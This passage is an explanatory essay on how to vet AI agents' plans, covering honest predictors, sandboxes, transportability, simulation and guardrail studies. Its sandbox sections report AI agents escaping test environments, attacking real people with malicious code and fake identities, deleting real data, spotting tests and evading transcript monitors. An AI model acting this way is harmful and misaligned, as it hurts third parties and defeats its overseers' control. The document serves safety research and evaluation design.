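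Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to train a predictor that has no such interests. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its target is the probabilities that follow from that dataset and a prior. Their proposal, which develops the Scientist AI, requires consequence-invariant training, meaning that nothing in the training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. This also rules out saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one that made the fewest errors in use. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of actions, including the effects of publishing its own forecasts.

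One of their examples shows why they want this. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the probability the predictor has published, kept between 25% and 75%. Any forecast within those limits is correct once published. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards a target while making only accurate forecasts, so rewarding accuracy would not prevent steering. If the training also favoured predictors whose use led to certain outcomes, it could select one that steers.

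The formal condition requires a consequence-invariant predictor to give the same answers if two futures that the prior treats as interchangeable swap places, and the training process must respect the same symmetry. In the example, up and down are interchangeable, so any pull towards +10 on one side of zero must be matched by an equal pull towards −10 on the other. The predictor therefore cannot drive the number to +10 from every starting point. It could still drive the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that the condition is hard to verify by observing a predictor's behaviour.

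For plan vetting, such training would remove the incentive to reject plans to avoid being tested, because the predictor would gain nothing from a rejection. But it also limits how people can correct the predictor, because the outcome of an approved plan that goes wrong cannot enter the current training run. The outcome may be used only in a later run, as an ordinary record in a larger dataset, so a known error can persist until then.

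The larger dataset will still contain no outcomes for rejected plans. The proposed model represents how its observations were selected, so an honest predictor could in principle account for the company having executed only plans it had approved. But the predictor would then be uncertain about the missing outcomes, and if that uncertainty raises the forecast risk above the guardrail's threshold, the company will reject the same kind of plan again.

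Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy depends on a condition much like the one for decision markets. They assume that, as the dataset grows, it comes to reveal everything that observable facts could reveal about the true causal model. A fact is directly observable only if there is a positive probability that somebody will record it, so the outcome of a plan that nobody will ever execute is not directly observable.

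Their safety theorem does not cover wrongful rejections either. It defines a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the risk of harm too far above the risk from withholding every answer. A predictor that led the guardrail to withhold everything would therefore count as safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where it carries its own risks need separate analysis, such as rejecting an urgent security update.

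### An honest predictor still needs data

A predictor can keep rejecting a good plan because it gains from the rejection or because it has no evidence that the rejection is wrong. Better data will not make a strategic forecaster honest, since the expert in the solar example already knew the right answer. Consequence-invariant training might produce a perfectly honest predictor that still rejects good plans for lack of evidence.

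Showing the predictor that it is wrong takes somewhat fewer executions than motivating it to be accurate. If the company trusts the predictor to be honest, it can count harms without multiplying any scores. Suppose again that the predictor forecasts a 90% chance of harm for every rejected plan, while the true rate is 50%. If the company executes ten rejected plans at random and five cause harm, that is strong evidence against the forecast, because a true rate of 90% would produce five or fewer harms only about 0.16% of the time. At the rate in the earlier example, ten executions would take about ten years, compared with 29 years for the noisy scores, but the company would still have carried out five harmful plans.

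With an honest predictor, the company also does not have to give every rejected plan a chance of being executed. It can exclude any plan that might be catastrophic and choose plans whose failure would do little harm, though the predictor may learn little from these about the rest. The outcomes need not come from the live system if the company can execute a rejected plan in an isolated copy.

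## What can experiments in a sandbox teach?

A sandbox is an isolated copy of a real system in which testers execute actions. A company with a sandbox can carry out the plans its predictor rejected and damage only the copy. These include deleting data without a backup, which no careful engineer would do on the live database.

### Copy, execute, record, restore

The tester takes a snapshot, a full copy of the system's state at one moment, and starts the copy on machines that cannot reach the live system. The tester then runs the plan in the copy and records what changed, such as altered files, failed requests and stopped services. After restoring the copy from the snapshot, the tester can run the plan again, try a different plan, or let the copy run undisturbed for the same length of time as a comparison.

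The results are interventional data, because the tester sets the action. If the company's log holds no deletions without a backup, the tester can run 500 of them in the sandbox. The tester can also start from one snapshot and compare a run with the plan to a run without it, which comes close to answering a counterfactual question about that state.

If the software is deterministic, a thousand runs from one snapshot all give the same result and provide no more evidence than one. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so testers who want to use it need snapshots from many days and many parts of the system.

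Sandboxes are best at revealing effects that are mechanical, local and fast. The migration in Madapathi's example, which removes a constraint that other services rely on, would probably cause visible errors within minutes if the sandbox included those services. Testers would not see a customer give up on the company two months later. They can replay a month of recorded customer requests in the sandbox, but those customers were using a system that still worked, so testers cannot learn from the recording how they would have reacted to a fault.

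The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, uses sandboxes to study what AI agents can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that mimic real ones. An agent gets a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone for many steps. Virtual machines separate the agent from the institute's other systems. One exercise in July 2026 compared two ranges over 122 runs with seven models.

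### Carrying a result over to the real system

Medical researchers have to decide whether a trial in one city says anything about another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, take a trial in Los Angeles that measured a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers in their example are older on average, so the overall effect there will differ. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is

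P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the star marks New York. The first factor comes from the experiment in Los Angeles. The second is each age group's share of New York's population, which researchers can look up without treating anyone there. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if researchers can compute it from experiments in one place and only observations in the other. A plan-vetting predictor needs effects that are transportable from the sandbox to the live system, since testers can experiment in the sandbox but should only observe the live system.

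Suppose that deleting a table causes harm in 50% of cases where another service depends on the table and in 1% of cases where none does. In the sandbox, 5% of the tables have such a dependency. In the live system, 40% do. The two harm rates are

sandbox: 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345, or 3.45%,

live system: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.206, or 20.6%.

A guardrail with a 5% threshold would approve the plan based on the raw sandbox figure, although the real risk is about six times as high. To correct the figure, the company has to count dependencies in the live system, which harms nobody. It should count carefully, because every ten percentage points of dependency add 4.9 percentage points to the risk.

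Testers can also choose which tables to delete in the sandbox, which they could not do with the engineers' log. If they delete 1,000 tables at random, only about 50 will have dependencies, and the 95% confidence interval for the live rate will run from about 15% to 26%. If they instead pick 500 tables with dependencies and 500 without, the interval will narrow to about 19% to 22%.

All of this assumes that a dependency is equally dangerous in both places. To make such assumptions explicit, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what influences what and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. It does not matter if people choose the action more often in one setting, as when testers delete tables all day and engineers rarely do, because the experiment sets the action. If every mechanism might differ, we can learn nothing about the real system from the experiment. For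 the cases in between, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that determines from the diagram whether an effect is transportable and, if so, supplies the formula. People who know both systems still have to mark the diagram.

Reweighting can go wrong even with good data. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers did not record age and use language proficiency as a stand-in. Proficiency has no effect on the outcome, and New Yorkers with a given level of it may be much older or younger than their counterparts in Los Angeles. Similarly, in the deletion example, suppose the testers sort tables by whether the name begins with "tmp", and 1% of such tables have dependencies in the sandbox but 30% do in the live system. Reweighting by name would then apply the sandbox's 1.5% harm rate for "tmp" tables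 to the live system, where the true rate is 15.7%. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit both a situation that requires reweighting and one in which it would be an error, so the testers may not be able to detect the mistake from their records.

A different formula applies when the action changes z. Deleting a table tends to make other services flood the database with repeated requests. If z is whether such a flood happens, the correct weight is how often floods would happen after a deletion, P\*(z | do(x)), rather than how often they happen on an ordinary day. If nobody has deleted such a table in the live system, the company also has to work out that probability from the sandbox, which takes further assumptions.

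### What the sandbox leaves out

Reweighting needs some sandbox cases for every circumstance that matters. If the testers copied the database but none of the services that use it, they would have no data on tables with dependencies. The plan's risk could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. The empty row in the engineers' log caused the same kind of uncertainty.

Testers can fix that by copying the services as well, but they cannot copy the company's customers or the other firms whose software connects to its own. A sandbox also won't show effects that appear only at full scale. And a step that passes its own check can still lead to a violation later in the plan.

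AISI had this difficulty when it tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer networks. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and more runs on the same ranges would not have answered that question.

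### When containment fails

Making a sandbox more realistic can make it less isolated. UK AISI had connected its test ranges to the open internet so that agents could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. In 10 of the 122 runs in July 2026, agents used the connection to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

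AISI had left that connection open on purpose, but in the four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it was open by mistake. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional one, which had almost the same name, and downloaded and deleted user data. That summer, several OpenAI models did break out of an isolated test environment, as OpenAI disclosed on July 21 (cited in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

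Each sandbox trial carries some risk, and the total risk grows with the number of trials. If containment failed once in 10,000 runs, the 30,000 runs needed to show that a harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 would produce three leaks on average. Leaks also tend to cluster, because one wrong setting can expose every run. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments from the same outside partner, and in one incident four separate runs attacked the same company.

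Testers may not notice a leak. Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts but missed the fourth because the search left out a set of tests with internet access. It also checked whether a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the monitor saw only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's written reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%.

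UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute now requires a reason for any internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an action during the run. These precautions matter most when the sandbox contains an AI agent, because an agent with a hard task may look for another way to complete it, whereas a migration script only executes a fixed list of commands. AISI found that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

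### When the agent suspects a test

A copy of a database responds to a command in the same way as the original, but an AI agent may behave differently in a sandbox because it can look for signs of a test and act on what it finds. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a sandboxed agent to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was running it, and worked out that this was a test. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent kept finding others. Removing everything may not work either, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue.

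Models sometimes consider whether they are being tested without being asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Tests can be made more convincing, though. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built an environment for coding agents, and the models could barely tell its runs from real use.

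In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the agent's suspicion that it is being tested is another circumstance z that differs between sandbox and reality. For example, a hypothetical agent might skip a safety check in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90% of sandbox runs and 10% of live ones, it will skip the check in 2.9% of sandbox runs and 18.1% of live ones.

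A sandbox can also overstate how often a model would do harm. Anthropic built simulated versions of its incidents and ran each model 150 times on an exercise that nobody could complete within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. Since this was true, the models might behave better in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing while connected to the real internet. The transport formula also requires P\*(z), the frequency of conditions like these in deployment, and Anthropic says it does not know how often they arise, an impossible task being one example.

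Even with that number, reweighting would require knowing what the agent believed in each run, and its written reasoning is only a proxy for those beliefs, much as language proficiency is only a proxy for age. In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by saying that Claude appeared to believe the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

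Testers can learn more by restoring a run to an earlier point, changing one piece of evidence and letting the agent continue. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7. With the original transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A forceful note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it had permission, and hardly at all on further signs that the target was real.

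Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, applied the method to the AISI incident. A tool made up realistic responses, so nothing reached a real network. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to suggest that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But when they asked the model about the situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, so asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for running it.

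The method is less reliable for models that recognise tests well. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it more often considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the test is a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, so a sandbox gives better grounds for rejecting an agent's plan than for approving it.

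A company can avoid part of the problem by testing a script instead of an agent. The agent writes out every command in advance, the testers run the script in the sandbox, and the company then runs the same script on the live system. The agent's suspicions cannot change what a fixed script does, although reviewers should still check that no command in it depends on signs of a test. This works for a database migration, but not for a task in which the agent must see the result of each step before choosing the next.

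## Can simulation predict the effects of actions nobody has tried?

Simulation means computing an action's outcome from a model without executing the action anywhere. Testers can simulate a company's customers, whom they cannot put in a sandbox, or a chemical plant, since a second plant could also explode and would cost as much as the first. A simulation harms nobody, and a computer can repeat it thousands of times. But the predicted outcome can be wrong wherever the model is wrong.

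### Known laws and learned models

Some simulators calculate from known laws. In an invented example, operators have run a chemical reactor only between 340 and 350 kelvin, and a plan would run it at 370. For many reactions, the Arrhenius equation describes how the rate depends on the absolute temperature T:

rate ∝ exp(−E / RT).

R is the gas constant, and E is the reaction's activation energy, which the operators can measure at the temperatures they already use. If E is 80 kilojoules per mole, raising the temperature from 350 to 370 kelvin makes the reaction run, and give off heat, about 4.4 times as fast. A straight line through the rates at 340 and 350 kelvin would predict a factor of only 2.1. The law gives the operators a better forecast than their records alone, as long as the same reaction dominates. If a second reaction starts at 365 kelvin, the simulator will not include it unless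 a chemist has added it.

Engineers often have no such law, but they can instead train a world model on data from the system. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. Operators can check whether a reactor is still in the range where an equation holds, but it is much harder to tell where a neural network stops being accurate.

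Some learned models also predict only what matters for their task. Such a model can treat two situations as the same because they have the same expected reward, even if they differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a model that forecasts storage costs may not learn to distinguish tables with a backup from tables without one.

### Asking a language model what would happen

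A faster method is to describe the situation to a language model and ask it to write what would happen next. An early example is ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023. An AI agent works on a task and calls software tools, and GPT-4 makes up the tools' responses (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*). GPT-4 stood in for 311 tools in 144 test cases. This took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox.

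In ToolEmu's test cases, the user's instructions are harmless but leave out something that matters for safety. One version of the emulator also sets up situations in which the agent is likely to fail (*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, 2025). Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be realistic, so nearly a third were false alarms.

The reviewers checked only the failures that ToolEmu flagged, so their results do not show how many real dangers GPT-4 left out of the situations it made up. For a plan-vetting predictor, a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm. Li and colleagues find that tests in more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks. This could be because emulated tools hide some dangers, but the tests also differ in their tasks and scoring.

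*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' predictions with real execution. Seven models received the full state of a small software system, a command, and the code that carries it out, and had to predict the system's reply and every change to its state. They predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on.

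A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly, including values the models could not know, such as the time on the system's clock. But many errors did not involve the clock. Liu and colleagues describe six models' answers for a command that added three valid wildlife sightings to a database. Four of the models predicted that the command would be rejected, for made-up reasons such as 38.75 being an invalid latitude. When a command changed five or more things, many models predicted that it would change nothing.

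A person who read only the models' replies would often have missed these errors. For commands that made at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. Madapathi's database migration could cause the same problem, because the script would report success and the missing constraint would show up only in the database's state.

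The seven models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have replaced, so the scores may be out of date. A company that has the code can also run it in a sandbox and get the right answer. Imagined outcomes would be more useful when there is no code to run, as when predicting customers' reactions to a price rise. Liu and colleagues say such settings need separate validation.

### Combining mechanisms learned from harmless actions

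The best argument for simulation is that a learner can study each part of a system through harmless actions and then calculate what happens when several parts change at once. Madapathi states this in terms of structural causal models. If each variable has its own rule with only a few inputs, and an action replaces only the rules of the variables it sets, a learner can combine rules it learned separately to predict the effect of a combination of changes that appears nowhere in its data.

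Imagine a website with two database servers and a cache, which stores the answers to common requests so that the servers don't have to compute them again. Each server normally runs at 30% of its capacity. Engineers once switched off the cache, and the load on each server rose to 55%. Another time they shut down one server, and the load on the other rose to 60%. Neither action did harm, and nobody has done both at once.

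A predictor that simply adds the two increases would forecast a load of 30 + 25 + 30 = 85%, which looks safe. A simulator that contains the rule for sharing requests would divide the total load by the number of running servers:

(2 × 55%) / 1 = 110%.

The remaining server would be overloaded. The simulator has predicted a harm that no record contains, using data from two harmless actions. The number of trials avoided grows quickly with the size of the system. Engineers can test each of 20 switches alone in 20 trials, but testing every combination would take more than a million.

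The calculation depends on each rule staying the same when other parts of the system change. If the website automatically sent fewer requests whenever a server was missing, 110% would be too high. The rules must also hold at the values they are used for, and the engineers have never seen a server above 60%. They can use the simulator to predict that demand would exceed capacity, but not whether the site would slow down or fail completely as other services repeated their requests. They would need data or a theory about overloaded servers to predict how bad the harm would be.

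### A test on artificial systems

Madapathi tested the argument on seven artificial systems whose rules are known, five with 10 variables and two with 20. At each step, a variable's new value depends on the previous values of a random set of variables, plus noise. The causal model has a small neural network for each variable and learns which variables influence which. To simulate an action, it fixes the chosen variable at its new value and lets the effects spread from the next step onwards. The competing models feed the whole state and the action into a single network.

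The planner, described earlier, discards candidate actions that look unsafe within three simulated steps. An action counts as unsafe if one particular variable reaches a threshold within those steps. Madapathi chose the variable with the most direct and indirect causes, so that a model has to follow effects through the system to predict the harm. The score reported earlier, called the normalised violation rate, is

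(v − v₀) / (v₁ − v₀),

where v is the planner's rate of unsafe choices, and v₀ and v₁ are the rates with the true rules and with the assumption that nothing will change. In one of the 10-variable systems, these rates were 7.6%, 3.7% and 37.7% for the causal model, which gives a score of 3.9/34, or about 0.11.

The causal model's lead on the 10-variable systems was within the noise when each action set one variable, as in training. Madapathi then let the planner choose actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in the training data. On the 10-variable systems, the causal model scored 0.18 and the best competitor 0.28 (lower is better). On the 20-variable systems, the scores were 0.40 and 0.54. The causal model's advantage was clearer for these untried actions, which supports the argument about combinations.

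Madapathi told the best competitor's planner exactly which variables each action sets, and had it overwrite those variables in the model's prediction. Without this correction, the competitor scored 0.40 on the 10-variable systems. So more than half of its uncorrected disadvantage came from misrepresenting the action itself, which engineers can often fix without learning anything new about the system.

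A version of the causal model that had to learn its own internal variables scored 0.73 on the same task, worse than every competitor. It applied an action on the third observed variable, for example, to its third internal variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond. Combining mechanisms therefore requires somebody to choose the right variables first. For the table deletions, an engineer would have to know that backups and dependencies matter.

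No other planner performed nearly as well as the one with the true rules. Even a causal model given the correct diagram of influences scored 0.16 on the two-variable actions. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to noise in the data from which the model learned the rules and in the measurement of each simulation's starting state.

Madapathi claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the causal model made 36 times fewer unsafe choices than a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The causal model in that version had learned no links between variables, and the task tested only whether a model could recognize that setting a variable to a dangerous value is dangerous. The dangerous values also lay outside the range of the training data. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's rate of unsafe choices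 fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

That correction shows that a learned model can be accurate within the range of past actions and fail just outside it. The new experiments test new combinations of actions within that range. They do not test actions more extreme than any in the records, such as heating a reactor beyond its usual temperatures.

### How much harm was in the training data?

Each model learned from 10,000 steps, about half of which included a random intervention. In a 10-variable system, that is about 500 randomised trials per variable. A plan-vetting predictor would rarely have such data for dangerous actions. For example, nobody should set a power grid's controls at random to collect it.

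The training data also included many unsafe outcomes. Madapathi set the threshold so that about 30% of random one-variable actions would count as unsafe. At that rate, about 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 interventions in the training data would have led to an unsafe outcome. The models were therefore trained on what happens beyond the threshold, as if the website's engineers had already overloaded their servers many times.

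The causal model still had an advantage with less data. On three of the 10-variable systems, Madapathi trained models on only 500 steps, which contain about 250 interventions. The causal model scored 0.29 on two-variable actions, and the best competitor, this time without the correction, scored 0.48. But even this smaller dataset would have included around 75 unsafe outcomes. Madapathi's experiments do not include a more relevant test, which would be to remove every step in which the dangerous variable was near its threshold, train the models on the remaining steps, and check whether the planner still avoided the danger.

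### Do forecasts make language-model agents safer?

Madapathi's systems contain no language models. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails in which one language model forecasts the consequences of another's actions. The experiments used simulated household tasks and simulated office work with rules about which tools and information an agent may use.

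They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acts without forecasts. In the second, it may ask for a forecast and can ignore it. In the third, a guard obtains a forecast for each action that needs checking, and if the forecast is bad, it blocks the action and asks the agent for a different action. The third is closest to a plan-vetting predictor. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster. The table gives scores out of 100 for the office tasks, with safety first and task completion second.

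| Model | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Enforced by a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

On the office tasks, the guard raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points. The smallest gain may be noise, because Qwen's safety score without forecasts varied by 2 points between separate sets of runs. Optional forecasts made two of the models slightly less safe. On the household tasks, the guard raised the share of Gemini's runs confirmed as both safe and successful from 20% to 33%, but lowered that share for the other three models. It also increased the number of tokens (units of text) processed about sixfold on the office tasks and threefold on the household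 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts directly on recorded runs, where models predicted whether each of the next few actions would break a rule. Several models found noticeably fewer of the real violations in later actions than in the first, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 break a rule, a model that never predicts a violation is 95% accurate.

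The design of the test may explain some of this decline. The forecaster has to predict what the agent's sixth action will be before it can predict whether that action will break a rule. A predictor given the complete plan in advance would already have the actions, so it might do better over several steps. It would still have to predict how each step changes the conditions for the next.

### Safety scores with false forecasts

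A guard might make an agent safer for reasons other than the accuracy of its forecasts. To test this, Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B, so that the guard approved actions it would have blocked and blocked those it would have approved. The safety score rose to 90.1, the highest of any arrangement, while completion fell to 13.7. The guard probably blocked most ordinary actions, so the agent did too little to break many rules.

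A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a predictor forecasts consequences accurately. The completion score must also be high, and even then it helps to check whether the content of the forecasts affects the results. Another test replaced the explanation given to the agent with irrelevant text, while the guard still used the original judgement of whether an action was risky. Compared with normal forecasts, safety rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. The explanations seem to have helped the agent find a permitted way to finish its task more than they helped it avoid violations.

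Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with sandbox results. They ran each action in a copy of the current state before taking it, and checked the outcome against the safety rules. The sandbox method scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, compared with 85.1 and 82.4 for ordinary forecasts. By these scores, running an action in a sandbox first was no better than having a language model predict its effects.

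The language model's forecasts may still have been less accurate than execution. The sandbox tested one action at a time, which can miss violations later in a plan. The safety checks may also have missed some problems, and the agent could ignore what it had learned once it moved on to the next action. In one office task, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published a document without checking it further. A company that vets whole plans should therefore simulate or execute the complete sequence, even if every step has passed on its own.

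### Where guardrails get their examples of harm

Other researchers report much larger benefits. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model predicts each proposed action's immediate effect and its effect on the rest of the task, without simulating the steps in between. If every option looks too risky, the guardrail explains the problem and the agent revises its plan.

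On OS-Harm, a set of tasks with ordinary desktop software, the agent followed the safety policies in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35% of them, up from 22%. On WASP, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%.

The agent in these tests used GPT-4o, an older model than those in Zhao and colleagues' study, so it had more room to improve. SafePred also gives the agent detailed advice on how to change its plan. When Chen and colleagues removed this advice, completion on tasks with delayed risks fell from 35% to about 20%, so some of the benefit comes from better planning. On WASP, the main task is to recognise a malicious instruction, which a guardrail can often do without much forecasting. HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that makes no forecasts, reached 92.9% compliance on WASP.

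The tasks with delayed risks are closer to what a plan-vetting predictor must do. In one of the paper's examples, an agent changes the computer's main version of Python to get a project running, which breaks other programs that depend on it. With SafePred, the agent complied in all of these tasks, but it already complied in 93.2% of them without a guardrail, so the test could show little improvement. A language model judged compliance, and it might miss the same problems as the language model that made the forecasts.

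SafePred's definitions of harm come from written safety policies, and its predictions about what actions do come from the text its language model was trained on, rather than from observed accidents. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model on about 1,500 predictions that larger models had made about OS-Harm tasks. If the larger models were wrong about an action's consequences, the smaller one was trained to repeat the error.

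This can work well for the Python example because many programmers have made that mistake and written about it. Like the Scientist AI, the guardrail has much less information about an action when nobody has written about it.

*DreamGuard* (2026) trains its world model first on recorded sequences of agents' actions, then on labels that mark where a hazard arises. This ties the forecasts more closely to what agents have done. But the labelled hazards must come either from dangerous actions that agents have already taken, perhaps in a sandbox, or from examples that people have written based on what they believe would happen.

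### What a simulator can add

A simulator works out the consequences of the data and assumptions that people put into it. These consequences can be new to everyone, as with the overloaded server. But if the chemist leaves a reaction out of the reactor model, running the model more often will never reveal that reaction.

Simulated trials therefore cannot replace real ones in the rule of three. After 30,000 harmless runs, the company can be fairly confident that the rate of harm in the simulator is below 1 in 10,000. But suppose its engineers think there is a 2% chance that the simulator lacks a mechanism that would make the plan fail. The plan's risk is then at least 2%, and more runs will not lower it.

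Searching for good plans makes the simulator's errors more dangerous. Wang and colleagues note that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner writes 100 plans, each with a true risk of 10%, and the simulator's risk estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would wrongly approve each plan with a probability of about 5%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is over 99%, and the planner will submit a plan that passes.

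Requiring approval from a second simulator of the same quality would reduce this chance to about 20% if the two made independent errors. Two models trained on the same records will probably share many errors, so the improvement would be smaller. A second simulator built from physical laws might help more than another neural network.

A simulator can also show whether an unknown matters for the decision. The website's engineers do not know how their servers behave above full capacity, but they can run the simulation under several assumptions, from slower responses to complete failure. If even the mildest assumption leads to unacceptable delays, they can reject the plan without finding out which assumption is true. If the plan is acceptable under some assumptions but not others, they can measure the real behavior by overloading a spare server in a sandbox before anyone touches the live site.

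## What can natural experiments and past accidents teach?

Events in the real system can reveal mechanisms that a simulator lacks. In a natural experiment, an event that nobody designed as a test changes an action almost at random, which reveals the action's effect. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes how the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used one to study schooling. American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each extra year of education, but those who stayed at school longer may have been more talented. Pupils born in the same year all started school on the same date and could leave at a certain age, so those with early birthdays could leave with less schooling. Angrist and Krueger compared people born early and late in the year, and estimated that an extra year of education raised earnings by 9%.

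A plan-vetting predictor can learn from a natural experiment or past accident without causing further harm. The data also come from the real system and its customers, which a sandbox cannot copy.

### An outage as an experiment

Suppose a company's AI agents need approval from an automatic service before they send customers a bulk message. On ordinary days, they send a message in 10% of cases. The service sometimes fails for a day at random. A design fault then lets the agents send messages without approval, and they do so in 60% of cases. Customers complain in 3% of cases on ordinary days and 8% on outage days.

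In every 100 cases, an outage changes the action in 50 and adds 5 complaints. If outages affect complaints in no other way, all 5 come from those 50 cases, so

effect of sending = (8% − 3%) / (60% − 10%) = 5/50 = 10 percentage points.

*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) uses prices and sales from a New York fish market to estimate how buyers respond to price. A simple regression suggests that they buy about 0.54% less fish when the price is 1% higher. But prices also rise on days when buyers want more fish, which hides part of their response to price. Storms at sea make fish scarce without changing how much people want to eat. On stormy days, the average log price was 0.33 higher than on other days, and the average log quantity was 0.36 lower. The ratio of the quantity difference to the price difference is about −1.1, so buyers respond about twice as strongly as the regression suggests.

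The 10 points in the message example apply to cases where the agent sends the message if the service is down but not if it is working. Economists call these cases compliers. Such data cannot show the effect in cases where the action always happens or never happens, as Athey and Imbens explain in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016). In 40% of cases, the agents send nothing even during an outage. If messages in those cases would cause complaints half the time, the company could not tell from this data.

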